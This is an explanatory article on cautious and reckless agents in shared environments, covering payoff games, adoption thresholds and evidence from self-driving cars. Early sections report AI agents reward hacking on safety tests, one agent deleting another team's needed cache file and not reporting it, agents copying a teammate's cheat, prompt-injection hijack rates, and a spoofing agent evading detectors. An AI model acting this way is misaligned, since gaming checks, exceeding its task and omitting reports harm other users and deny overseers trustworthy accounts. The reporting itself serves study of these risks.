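# Cautious and reckless AI agents in a shared environment: exploitation, influence and adoption thresholds

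## What it means for cautious and reckless agents to share an environment

Automated agents now share environments such as roads, markets and company networks with people and with one another. Some take more risks than others, and how well each does depends partly on how the others behave. Suppose two cars reach opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. The first runs software that always gives way, and the second has a driver who never does. The first car stops, the second crosses, and nobody gets hurt. If they meet there every morning, the first loses perhaps twenty seconds a day and the second saves the same amount. Two cars that never gave way would crash, while two that always did would hesitate for a few seconds until one crept forward.

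People draw opposite lessons from cases like this. The careful car loses time to the careless one, which looks like exploitation, but by stopping it also prevents a crash and so makes the other driver safer. Both descriptions are correct, and which matters more may depend on how many cars of each sort use the bridge. There could therefore be a critical share of cautious agents above which safety improves for everyone or caution sustains itself. Traffic engineers, game theorists and, more recently, researchers who run populations of language-model agents have all looked for such a share, though they have not all meant the same thing by it.

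### Caution, recklessness and what they are not

A *cautious agent* gives up speed, priority or profit to lower the risk of harm to itself or others, while a *reckless agent* accepts a higher risk of harm to gain those things. *Conditional caution* depends on the other party. For example, a conditionally cautious driver might yield to cautious drivers but hold her place against reckless ones. *Exploitation* is a gain that one agent takes from another because it expects the other to give way. A driver exploits an oncoming car if he barges across the bridge because he recognises the car as automated and knows it will stop. If he would barge across whoever was coming, he is reckless but has not strictly exploited anyone.

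All of these terms describe patterns of behaviour over many encounters, and they are compatible with almost any goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "disposition" for traits of an AI agent that are largely independent of its assigned goal but still affect how it pursues that goal. For example, two delivery robots both told to arrive by noon can differ in whether they cross on amber.

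Caution is also different from competence. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on the rules for letting an emergency vehicle through. One copy learned the American convention of pulling over to the right, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. On the same simulated road, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Both fine-tuned copies had learned to yield, but they blocked the emergency vehicle because they yielded in incompatible directions.

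Recklessness also doesn't imply a wish to do harm. The driver who never gives way would rather not crash, but he accepts a higher risk of it than the other driver does. An agent with a hostile purpose may be very careful, like a burglar who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped.

AI agents already differ a great deal in disposition. Gray Swan, a security firm, launched a public record of safety tests called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tests measures reward hacking, which means cheating to pass the check on a task instead of doing the task. Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary jobs in 25 scenarios and recorded the share of runs in which the agent cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest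 rates as 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, so even models from the same company can differ widely. The margins of error are wide (for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, the interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences in rank mean little, but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too large to be explained by error.

One incident from these tests closely fits the definition of recklessness, because the agent completed its task in a way that harmed another team in the shared environment. The agent was assigned to free up space in a build cache, a store of half-finished software that several teams used. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team still needed, then finished without filing a report.

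Cheating on tasks is only one sign of recklessness. An agent that never tampers with a scorer might still bid too aggressively in an auction, or take a risk that no rule forbids. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts behaviour as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit, and much risk-taking does neither. The institute also treats its rates as lower bounds, because the automated monitor that reads the models' actions may miss some cases. A low cheating rate also does not guarantee that an agent will stay cautious when others interfere with it, since an attacker who hijacks a normally cautious agent can make it act recklessly. Gray Swan separately tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Two Google models, Gemini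 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, had the best results, with attackers hijacking them at rates of 2.3% and 2.5%, according to Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026).

### The payoff table and three games

Game theory reduces an encounter between two agents to a table of payoffs. Each agent behaves either cautiously or recklessly, and each entry in the table gives the payoff to the agent whose behavior is listed on the left.

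| | The other is cautious | The other is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious agent gets** | R | S |
| **Reckless agent gets** | T | P |

The letters R, S, T and P are traditional, and in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) they stand for the reward of mutual cooperation, the sucker's payoff, the temptation and the punishment. The two moves are usually called "cooperate" and "defect". Replacing cooperation with caution is reasonable only where one agent's caution benefits the other, unlike, for example, a driver's caution in wearing a helmet.

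Two comparisons settle most of what follows. Against a cautious agent, does recklessness pay better than caution (T above R)? And does it pay better against a reckless one (P above S)? *Seasonal payoff variations and the evolution of cooperation in social dilemmas* lists the standard orderings:

| Game | Ordering | Better move against a cautious agent | Better move against a reckless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
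| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | Recklessness | Recklessness |
| Chicken (or Snowdrift) | T > R > S > P | Recklessness | Caution |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | Caution | Recklessness |

Two drivers approaching each other on a dark country road face a Prisoner's Dilemma over their headlights. Full beam lets a driver see farther, and so drive faster, whatever the oncoming driver does. But each loses more from being dazzled than they gain from using full beam, so both would do better if both dipped their lights. The argument for full beam is hard to escape because neither driver has to guess what the other will do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, each player needs to know only its own payoffs.

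The one-lane bridge is a game of Chicken. For each driver, going first is best, splitting a short delay is second best, waiting for the other car is worse, and a collision is worst. The right move depends on a guess about the other driver, because a driver should go if sure that the oncoming car will stop, and stop if sure that it won't. A driver known for always stopping can therefore end up waiting while others go first.

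As an example of a Stag Hunt, suppose two neighbours have gardens that back onto a river, and a flood barrier works properly only if each builds half of it. If both build, both stay dry, which is worth more than the cost of building. If only one builds, both are flooded. The builder has paid for half a wall, while the other has kept the money and perhaps gets slightly less water. Neither gains by letting a builder down, but each may still hold back for fear of being the only one to build.

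In the remaining combination, which game theorists call the harmony game, an agent does better by being cautious whether it meets a cautious agent or a reckless one, so there is no dilemma.

It is easy to put a real situation in the wrong row. If the cars at the bridge are moving at walking pace, a collision might only scratch a bumper, and a driver in a hurry might prefer that to waiting. P then rises above S, and the game changes from Chicken to a Prisoner's Dilemma. High stakes lower P instead. Hammond and colleagues argue that for two automated vehicles on one road, the harm from a collision so far exceeds the gain from risky overtaking that one can treat their goals as nearly identical.

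The payoffs alone do not reveal how an agent will behave, either. *Strategic behavior of large language models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 on these three games and the harmony game, framed in stories that ranged from a business meeting to a chat between friends, with 300 runs for every pairing of game and story. GPT-3.5 mostly defected, and its choices varied more with the story than with the game. GPT-4 responded to the payoffs but treated the games as only two kinds, and it played the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken almost alike. That is a serious mistake, because recklessness is the better reply to a reckless opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma but the worst possible reply in Chicken. These models are long out of date, but the experiment still shows why researchers have to measure an agent's disposition separately from the payoffs.

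### Three things called a threshold

The *cautious share* is the fraction of agents in an environment that are cautious. In *mixed traffic*, where automated and human-driven vehicles use the same road, researchers usually work with the penetration rate, the fraction of vehicles that are automated. Claims about a "critical mass" of cautious agents can mean any of three things:

- The *performance threshold* is the cautious share above which the whole system does better than it did with no cautious agents.
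- The *adoption threshold* is the cautious share above which caution pays better than recklessness, so that it spreads by itself.
- The *influence threshold* is the share of agents with fixed behaviour that is enough to flip the behaviour of the others.

A system can have one of these thresholds without the others. Suppose that a large number of agents meet in random pairs and play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs R = 2, T = 3, P = 0 and S = −5. In a mixed encounter, the reckless agent gains 3 and the cautious one loses 5, for a combined loss of 2. With no cautious agents, the average payoff is 0. It falls to −0.25 when a quarter of the agents are cautious, because there are now many mixed encounters and few between two cautious agents. It returns to 0 at one half and reaches 0.75 at three quarters. The system therefore has a performance threshold at 50% but no adoption threshold. When half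 the agents are cautious, a reckless agent averages 1.5 and a cautious one −1.5. Even when everyone else is cautious, a reckless agent gets 3 and a cautious one gets 2. If the agents can choose, they will drift back to recklessness from any starting point, including one where everybody was better off.

Suppose some drivers on a quiet, straight road do 50 kilometres an hour and others do 70, and drivers at different speeds get in each other's way. Counting both time and danger, two drivers who meet at 50 get 1 each, two who meet at 70 get 2 each, and a mismatched pair get nothing. Driving at 50 then pays better once more than two thirds of drivers do it (the discussion of how caution spreads gives the general formula), and from there it spreads to everyone. Caution here has an adoption threshold but no performance threshold, because it sustains itself even though everyone gets 1 when they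 could all have had 2 by driving at 70.

Influence works through imitation rather than payoffs. In a variant of the first population, agents ignore payoffs and copy the behaviour they saw most often in their last few encounters. The population also includes *committed agents*, which never change their behaviour and in this case are all cautious. If there are enough of them to make caution the behaviour the others see most often, the others become cautious too, even though each would still earn more by being reckless. If the others followed payoffs instead, no number of committed agents would change their behaviour.

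Copying of this kind is a realistic assumption for language models, and it can also spread recklessness. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which agents rarely cheated alone but cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat.

Each threshold therefore needs its own kind of evidence. A simulation that raises the share of automated cars step by step can locate a performance threshold, but it cannot show whether anyone would buy such a car or whether human drivers would start to imitate it.

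### Why so much of the evidence comes from roads

Traffic is the best-studied case for practical reasons. Everyone on a road uses the same space under the same rules, and the relevant quantities (speed, gaps, hard braking, collisions) are easy to measure. Engineers have long simulated drivers, and they can run the same stretch of motorway repeatedly at any penetration rate. A car is also a convenient unit to study because it is in one place at a time and its driving style usually changes slowly.

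Software agents lack most of these conveniences. They are easy to copy, and Hammond and colleagues expect networks of them to be larger, faster and more densely connected than the human networks they replace. A town's cars take years to replace, but an operator can start a thousand new trading agents in an afternoon. The share of cautious agents could therefore rise above or fall below any threshold before anyone had measured it. It is also unclear how to count copies. A thousand cautious agents running on one underlying model may count as a thousand agents or as a single agent whose mistakes occur a thousand times at once.

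Developers can also retune a model overnight, which changes every agent that runs on it. Carmakers can update driving software too, but people still drive many of the cars in mixed traffic, and a software update doesn't change how they drive. A researcher studying traffic can therefore usually treat each vehicle's disposition as fixed and vary only the mix, whereas with software agents both may change during the experiment.

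The most serious difference may be that a software agent can present itself more or less as it likes, whereas a driver can see much of what another car is doing and can sometimes tell from its sensors that it is automated. Hammond and colleagues describe work on spoofing, the placing of market orders meant to mislead other traders, in which the spoofing agent adapted to get past successive detectors, though it became less effective as it did so. Conditional caution relies on telling cautious agents from reckless ones, so a strategy that works at a junction may fail where a reckless agent can pass for a cautious one.

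Drivers and AI agents can also differ in who bears the harm. A reckless driver is usually in one of the cars that crash, so P is low for him too, which gives a driver in Chicken a reason to back down. The agent that emptied the build cache bore none of the damage. When harm falls mostly on third parties, or appears weeks later, a reckless agent may suffer very little from it, and results about driving will then tend to make caution look easier to sustain than it is.

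## When caution can be exploited

The argument that cautious agents will lose out to everyone else needs four premises:

1. A cautious agent always gives way when somebody contests its priority.
2. Others can recognise it as cautious.
3. Taking priority from it pays.
4. Nothing makes them pay for it later.

If all four are true, anyone who meets a cautious agent does best to go first, and the agent waits as long as there is someone to wait for. Most of the evidence concerns self-driving cars. It suggests that people recognise these cars and that some act on it, though the measured effects are modest. It is an exaggeration to say that the cars always give way. Whether anyone faces consequences for taking priority depends mostly on what operators and governments choose to do.

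### The crosswalk game

The best-known version of the argument is about pedestrians. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, modelled a crosswalk encounter as a game of Chicken between a pedestrian and a car, in which the pedestrian has much more to lose from a collision.

The pedestrian can cross now or wait for a gap. Crossing now saves a little time if the driver stops and may be fatal if the driver doesn't. Nearly all drivers would stop, but one might be drunk or looking at a phone, and the pedestrian can't tell which drivers those are. Suppose that crossing now saves ten seconds, and that the pedestrian considers a collision as bad as losing a hundred million seconds, or about three years. Crossing is then worth the risk only if fewer than one driver in ten million would fail to stop. (These figures are invented, but any realistic ones give a tiny fraction.)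 So the pedestrian waits, and careful drivers get priority because a few drivers are careless.

Pedestrians can exploit a car's caution if they know it will stop. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) explains that a self-driving car won't be drunk or distracted and will follow the law, so people can cross in front of it "with impunity". In Millard-Ball's model, the pedestrian yielded to a human driver but crossed in front of a self-driving car, according to UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*. A different belief about the driver is enough to change the pedestrian's behavior, even if the pedestrian's own stakes stay the same.

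The same reasoning applies away from crosswalks, where a pedestrian could stop a self-driving car just by stepping into the road. But at 50 kilometres an hour, even a car that brakes hard and without any delay travels about 14 metres before stopping, so it may hit anyone who steps out closer than that.

It isn't obvious who is exploiting whom here. American law gives pedestrians priority at crosswalks, but Millard-Ball told UC Santa Cruz that the authorities almost never enforce it. In most places drivers go first because they expect pedestrians to wait, which is exploitation in the sense used here. A self-driving car that stops at a crosswalk gives pedestrians back the priority that human drivers had been taking. Stepping out in front of the car mid-block is different, because pedestrians usually don't have priority there.

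Millard-Ball concluded that this strategic disadvantage could slow the adoption of self-driving cars, because the cars would crawl through busy districts while people walked in front of them. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him comparing this to driving down a street "filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". Some travellers would walk or cycle instead. The problem would remain even if every car were automated, because cars could cut in front of one another and rely on the other car to brake.

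Millard-Ball reached this conclusion with a model, and it seems to conflict with the growth of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports that the company's cumulative mileage rose from 127 million in September 2025 to 170 million that December. One reason may be that waiting bothers a passenger less than a driver. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* mentions a customer who had spent 130 hours in Waymos. He agreed that the trips often take longer, but he got work done on his laptop. Still, Millard-Ball was describing cities in which most cars drive themselves. No American city is close to that, so his prediction about adoption remains untested.

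### Putting the doubt back

If pedestrians step out because they are certain the vehicle will yield, a little uncertainty should be enough to make them hold back. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, describe a way to work out how much uncertainty is needed. They start from the freezing robot problem, in which a vehicle that always yields makes no progress in a busy place if everyone there learns to push in front of it.

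In the Sequential Chicken model, a pedestrian and a car move towards the same point along two lines of squares. On each turn, both simultaneously choose to advance one square or two. Each loses some time every turn, but a collision is far worse. Because both always move forward, the game has to end, and working backwards from the possible endings gives the best strategy. When the two are equally far from the crossing point, each does best to slow down with a certain probability, which rises as they get closer. There is still a small chance that neither slows down and they collide. That chance gives the pedestrian a reason to yield some of the time, which lets the car through. If one side has more to lose from a collision, as a pedestrian does, its best strategy is to yield more often.

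No carmaker could sell a car that hits people on purpose, however rarely, and Camara and Fox call that solution unethical. They propose milder penalties, imposed more often, such as sounding a horn, spraying water or edging into the pedestrian's personal space. In the invented example above, a one-in-ten chance of a penalty as unpleasant as a 100-second wait would deter the pedestrian as well as a one-in-ten-million chance of a collision. A fairly mild penalty is therefore enough to make the fourth premise false.

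The penalty has to feel real. Camara and Fox had pairs of volunteers walk towards each other in a laboratory and inferred from their movements how they weighed time against collisions. The volunteers behaved as if a collision was as bad as losing about three seconds, perhaps because they treated the exercise as a competition. People facing an oncoming car in virtual reality behaved as if almost no time saving was worth a collision.

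### Recognising a cautious car

A driver in Austin said in a video reported by InsideEVs that she goes first at stop signs whenever the other car is a Waymo, even when it isn't her turn, because she knows it will stop. This is a clear case of exploiting caution. (Other residents replied that Waymos had lately become more aggressive, which is one way operators can respond.) Her method depends on knowing which cars are Waymos and on their all driving alike. When she sees one Waymo give way, she learns something about the whole fleet, which she couldn't learn about other human drivers by watching one of them.

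Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, ran a field test with 18 drivers on a quiet Dutch road. The same professional drove the same Toyota at the same speeds in every run. To make the car look automated in some runs, the researchers fitted a dummy laser sensor to the roof and added a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver kept his hands low on the wheel. Each participant waited in a parking lot beside the road as the Toyota approached, and lowered a hand at the last moment when they would still have pulled out in front of it. Later in the run, the participant followed the Toyota and then overtook it.

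The drivers accepted significantly smaller gaps when the car looked automated. Before the last three runs with the "automated" car, some of them read a note saying that it avoided risks and predicted other road users accurately. Their average gap then fell from 8.8 seconds to 7.6. After overtaking, they also pulled back in 1.3 seconds ahead of the car, compared with 1.7 seconds for drivers without such a note. A note warning that the car might miss things had no measurable effect.

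Soni and colleagues noticed that participants changed their behaviour only in manoeuvres that put them in front of the test car, where the test car would have to do the braking. When they followed the car or drew alongside it, and were responsible for their own safety, they drove much as they did around an ordinary car. One would expect this pattern from people who rely on somebody else's caution. If many drivers cut in this way, the effect on traffic depends on how many cautious cars there are, as discussed later with Song's cut-in model.

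The test has obvious weaknesses. All 18 drivers were men, most worked in science or engineering, and the researchers had told them how to spot the automated car. They also indicated which gap they would take by lowering a hand, so their choices carried no risk. But because the car drove the same way in both conditions, the appearance of automation must have produced the difference. Drivers would presumably have responded the same way to an aggressive automated car if it were marked, at least until they learned how it drove, but not to a timid human driver in an unmarked car.

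Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, review this test alongside others, including one by Zhao and colleagues in which people driving behind an automated car changed their behaviour only when they could see that it was automated. In Soni and colleagues' summary of that experiment, which had ten drivers, those who believed in the technology followed the car more closely, while the sceptics stayed further back. Drivers who recognise an automated car can therefore give it either more room or less.

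*Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency* (Reddy, Raju and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 114 people in a driving simulator. The researchers recorded which gaps people accepted when joining a main road that carried automated cars, then built the results into a traffic simulation. Drivers on the side road waited longer as the share of automated cars rose. Leaving out the drivers' altered behaviour underestimated the delay by up to 75%. If people had mainly been pushing in front of the automated cars, their altered behaviour should have shortened the delay.

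Temperament may explain part of the disagreement. Reddy and colleagues cite work by Ma and Zhang, who showed people videos of encounters with automated cars. Aggressive and moderate drivers were more inclined to take advantage of an automated car than of a human driver, while defensive drivers treated the two alike.

### What drivers did around Waymos

All of these people knew they were taking part in research. Chung and colleagues instead studied ordinary traffic, using the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of 20-second clips recorded by Waymo's cars. They extracted 7,636 lane changes and, in each, compared the vehicle changing lane with the one it moved in front of.

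The researchers first sorted each vehicle's behaviour into two groups using k-means clustering, which groups similar cases without predefined labels. They used ten measurements for the vehicle changing lane, including how long the manoeuvre took and how sharply the vehicle crossed the line, and four measurements of speed and acceleration for the vehicle behind. They then labelled the gentler group of lane-changers and the group of following vehicles that slowed down to make room "cooperative", and the other groups "defective".

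| | Waymos that cooperated | Human drivers who cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| **When changing lane** | 69.0% | 57.9% |
| **When another vehicle moved in front** | 33.1% | 26.1% |

Waymos were more cooperative in both roles, but two thirds of them did not slow down to make room, which is evidence against the idea that such cars always give way. However, the method may undercount cooperation, because a car that had already left plenty of space would have no need to brake and would be labelled uncooperative.

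The outcome counts that Chung and colleagues publish also allow a more direct test of exploitation. Human drivers changed lanes aggressively 39% of the time when moving in front of a Waymo and 43% of the time when moving in front of another human driver. They made room 32% of the time when a Waymo moved in front of them and 25% of the time when a human driver did. Both differences count against the exploitation argument. They are small, and the situations may not have been comparable (if Waymos leave longer gaps, for example, drivers don't need to cut in aggressively), but the data show no sign that drivers treated Waymos worse than human drivers.

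Chung and colleagues next estimated the payoffs that would best explain the drivers' choices in each kind of encounter, given the speeds and gaps just before the lane change. They assumed that drivers usually, but not always, choose the option with the higher payoff. They then checked whether each event was a social dilemma, which roughly means that both vehicles would do better if both cooperated, but greed (T above R), fear (P above S) or both give a reason not to. About 4% of events were dilemmas for the vehicle changing lane, and about 11% were for the vehicle behind. Most of these were Stag Hunts or Prisoner's Dilemmas. Chicken, the game in Millard-Ball's argument, occurred in only 4 events for the vehicle changing lane and 54 for the vehicle behind.

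These results don't establish that caution on the road almost never puts a driver at a disadvantage. The payoffs are estimated from the drivers' own choices, so if most drivers hold their speed when somebody merges, holding speed is assigned the higher payoff. Nobody measured whether the drivers who made room arrived later. An event can also fall outside the definition of a dilemma because mutual aggression has a higher payoff than mutual cooperation, as it does for the vehicle behind in one example that Chung and colleagues work through. Chicken may be scarce simply because the data contain only completed lane changes. A game of Chicken over a lane often ends with one driver closing the gap and the other giving up, and the sample excludes those events.

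Finally, Chung and colleagues simulated a grid of 400 cells filled with automated and human-driven vehicles. Each vehicle's strategy was either to always cooperate or to always defect. On every turn, the vehicles played one of the observed lane changes against their neighbours. Each could then copy the strategy of a neighbour of its own type, and was more likely to do so if that neighbour had done better. Cooperation rose overall whether automated vehicles made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the traffic.

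The simulation couldn't have found a critical share of cooperators that caution needs in order to spread, because it always started with many cooperators. At the start, 51% of automated vehicles and 42% of human drivers cooperated, so raising the automated share from 20% to 80% only raised the initial share of cooperators from about 44% to 49%. Finding an adoption threshold would require starting from much lower shares. Chung and colleagues also had no data on lane changes between two automated vehicles, so they assumed that an automated vehicle's payoffs don't depend on what kind of vehicle it meets, which they call a strong assumption.

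They present the work as a method rather than as conclusions about Waymo, because the dataset contains inaccuracies that the three of them had already helped to document. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared the dataset with video they had shot from a helicopter above driverless taxis in Phoenix in January 2023. Waymo's clips date from before 2021, and the software that produced them smooths out sudden movements. The clips contain fewer short gaps between vehicles and less abrupt braking than the helicopter video.

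This fault is especially serious for the study of exploitation, because a driver who cuts in front of a cautious car leaves those same two traces in the data. It may also help explain a contradiction between two studies in Reddy and colleagues' review. Both used Waymo's open data to study how people drive behind its cars. Wen and colleagues found that people follow Waymos more closely than they follow human drivers, while Chunxi and colleagues found that they keep a greater distance.

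### What the exploited car loses

When the Austin driver takes her turn early, the Waymo, its passenger and anyone waiting behind lose a few seconds. Crash records can help show whether the Waymo also becomes less safe.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report trivial bumps, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). To make the counts comparable, the researchers read the companies' account of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

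Rear-end collisions bear most directly on exploitation, because a car that often brakes for other people might invite them.

| Rear-end collisions between two vehicles | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hit the vehicle in front** | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| **Took a hit from behind** | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |

Over some 50 million miles, Waymos rear-ended other vehicles twice, and other vehicles rear-ended them 13 times. At the human rate, there would have been about 22 of each. People therefore rear-end Waymos far more often than Waymos rear-end them, but probably less often than they rear-end one another. That last comparison is uncertain because the numbers are small. The 95% confidence interval for how often Waymos are rear-ended runs from 65% below the human rate to 3% above it.

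The comparison has other limits. Teoh and colleagues left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars didn't yet operate, and the human figure includes drunk and distracted drivers. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% for human drivers, which suggests the two groups used different streets. The study also doesn't rule out that Waymos would have even fewer crashes if nobody took advantage of them, but it does make it unlikely that exploitation has left them less safe than ordinary drivers.

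Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Half of those 48 happened while the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or red light, where any lawful driver would have stopped. Only six happened while it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. In another six of the 78 crashes, another road user either struck the side of a Waymo at an intersection or turned left across its path. Some of these people may have been counting on the Waymo to stop, but the crash reports don't show what they expected.

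The six crashes during yielding also show that one person can benefit from a car's caution while another is harmed by it. If a Waymo stops for a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, the pedestrian gets across, but a driver behind who wasn't expecting the stop may hit the Waymo. Similarly, a car from Zoox, a smaller robotaxi company, was in a left-turn lane when an oncoming car "accelerated abruptly". The Zoox braked and a vehicle ran into the back of it. Its test driver reported an injury, and the oncoming driver may never have known about the crash.

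### When stopping is the danger

Caution itself has caused some crashes. On a rainy Saturday in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. There was no shoulder, so it stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past the entrance ramp. Four vehicles got round it. After two minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. No vehicle touched the Waymo, but two people in the truck complained of back pain.

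This car raised the risk of harm by stopping completely. "If in doubt, stop" is a good rule on a city street, where a stationary car is mostly a nuisance, but a bad one just beyond a freeway ramp. The rule can fail on city streets too. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard but ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars less likely to move after a crash because of a 2023 case in which a robotaxi from its rival Cruise pulled over with a woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

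Waymo's other possible errors in the 78 crashes were mostly of this kind. One car was rear-ended after stopping for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. Another stopped in a crosswalk while turning right, and a cyclist crossing against a red light rode into its side. Only one case involved a moving Waymo hitting somebody when more caution might have helped. The car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 miles an hour to 6.

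Too much caution becomes more dangerous when many cars share it. In early April 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis appeared to shut down all over Wuhan at once, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Drivers can steer around one stalled car, as four did on US 101, but a fleet running the same software can block many roads at the same time.

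## When cautious agents make others safer, and when others take more risk in response

A car that avoids sudden stops can protect everyone behind it, including drivers who haven't noticed it and reckless ones who would never drive that way themselves. Engineers have smoothed traffic with a single steady car, first on a small closed track and then on a motorway. They measured smoother driving, which doesn't guarantee fewer crashes. Drivers who feel safer around cautious cars may also take less care, which would offset some of the benefit.

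### How a touch of the brakes becomes a jam

Traffic on a crowded motorway sometimes stops for no visible reason. Suppose Ann eases off the accelerator for a moment. Ben, following her, takes a second or so to react, and by then he is too close to Ann and still driving faster than she is. To get his gap back, he has to drive more slowly than she did. That gives Carol, behind Ben, a larger change to react to, so she slows even more. A few dozen cars further back, somebody has to stop. Cars keep joining the back of the jam while others drive away from the front, so the jam moves backwards along the road as a stop-and-go wave.

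A car-following equation describes how a driver reacts to the car in front. Zhao, Molnar and Yu (2024), in *Leveraging Cooperative Connected Automated Vehicles for Mixed Traffic Safety*, start from a common form of adaptive cruise control, the system that keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. In simplified form, it also serves as a rough model of a human driver:

acceleration = α × (preferred speed − own speed) + β × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

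For a driver who likes to stay T seconds behind the car ahead, the preferred speed is the gap (less the few metres people leave even when stationary) divided by T. A driver with a large α corrects the gap quickly, and one with a large β quickly matches the speed of the car ahead.

Suppose every driver has an α and a β of 0.2 per second and stays two seconds behind the car ahead, and the first car's speed varies by 1 metre per second above and below its average in a 30-second cycle. Although none of the drivers is reckless, the second car's speed then varies by 1.08 metres per second either way, the eleventh car's by 2.1 and the twenty-first car's by 4.3.

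A line of cars is *string stable* if a change in speed doesn't grow as it passes backwards from car to car. With this equation, the square of the ratio between a follower's variation in speed and the leader's is

(α²/T² + β²ω²) / ((α/T − ω²)² + (α + β)²ω²)

where ω is 2π divided by the length of the cycle in seconds. The ratio stays at or below 1 for every length of cycle if T is at least 2/(α + 2β). The drivers in the example would therefore need to stay 3.3 seconds behind. A cautious driver with the same reactions who stayed four seconds behind would pass on only 78% of the variation. That cancels the growth from three or four ordinary drivers, so about one car in every four or five would have to keep such a gap to stop this wave from growing.

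A driver with enough room can do better by holding the average speed of the traffic and letting the gap to the car ahead change. The gap grows when that car speeds up and shrinks when it slows down, while the drivers behind follow a car that is moving steadily. In the example, the gap must be able to shrink by about 5 metres to absorb the variation at the front of the line, and by about 20 metres behind the twenty-first car. A driver who is following too closely for that has to brake.

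This kind of caution has little downside. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) point out in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* that a car driving at the average speed covers the same distance in the same time, with less braking and accelerating. Its driver loses time only if others move into the gap ahead, unlike a driver who always stops at a one-lane bridge and loses time every morning.

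Smoothness and safety can still conflict. Zhao and colleagues note that when the car ahead brakes, a driver who brakes more gently makes the traffic behind smoother but is more likely to hit the car in front. Gentle braking is cautious only if the driver has already left enough distance to stop safely.

### One steady car among twenty

Stern and colleagues had university employees drive 21 cars around a single-lane circular track with a circumference of 260 metres. They told the drivers to drive as if in rush hour, not to overtake or tailgate, and to catch up whenever a gap opened. The last instruction kept the drivers from smoothing out the traffic themselves. In all three runs, a traffic wave appeared within three minutes, although nothing on the track could have caused it.

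The researchers then changed how one car controlled its speed. In the first run, a computer held a speed they had chosen and slowed down only when the gap to the car ahead became short. In the second, a trained human driver tried to do the same by watching the speedometer. In the third, which had 22 cars, the computer estimated the right speed from the car's average speed over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap. The table compares traffic while the wave was present with traffic during the best period under control.

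| Who controlled the car's speed | Hard braking, events per vehicle-kilometre | Fuel, litres per 100 km | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computer, at a chosen speed** | 8.58 → 0.12 | 24.6 → 14.1 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| **Trained human driver** | 9.50 → 2.27 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| **Computer, estimating the speed** | 9.66 → 2.47 | 29.0 → 20.9 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

The figures cover all the cars on the track. "Hard braking" here means slowing more sharply than a cutoff based on typical deceleration during the waves, so most of these events did not come close to a collision.

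The human driver produced much of the same effect, so the style of driving matters more than the automation. Speed also matters. In the first run, the best results came at 7.5 metres per second (27 kilometres an hour). At 8 metres per second, the controlled car was faster than the rest of the traffic and kept having to slow down, which brought the wave back. In the third run, while the computer controlled the car, drivers still braked harder and burned more fuel than they had before the wave formed, so the computer only partly restored the earlier smooth traffic.

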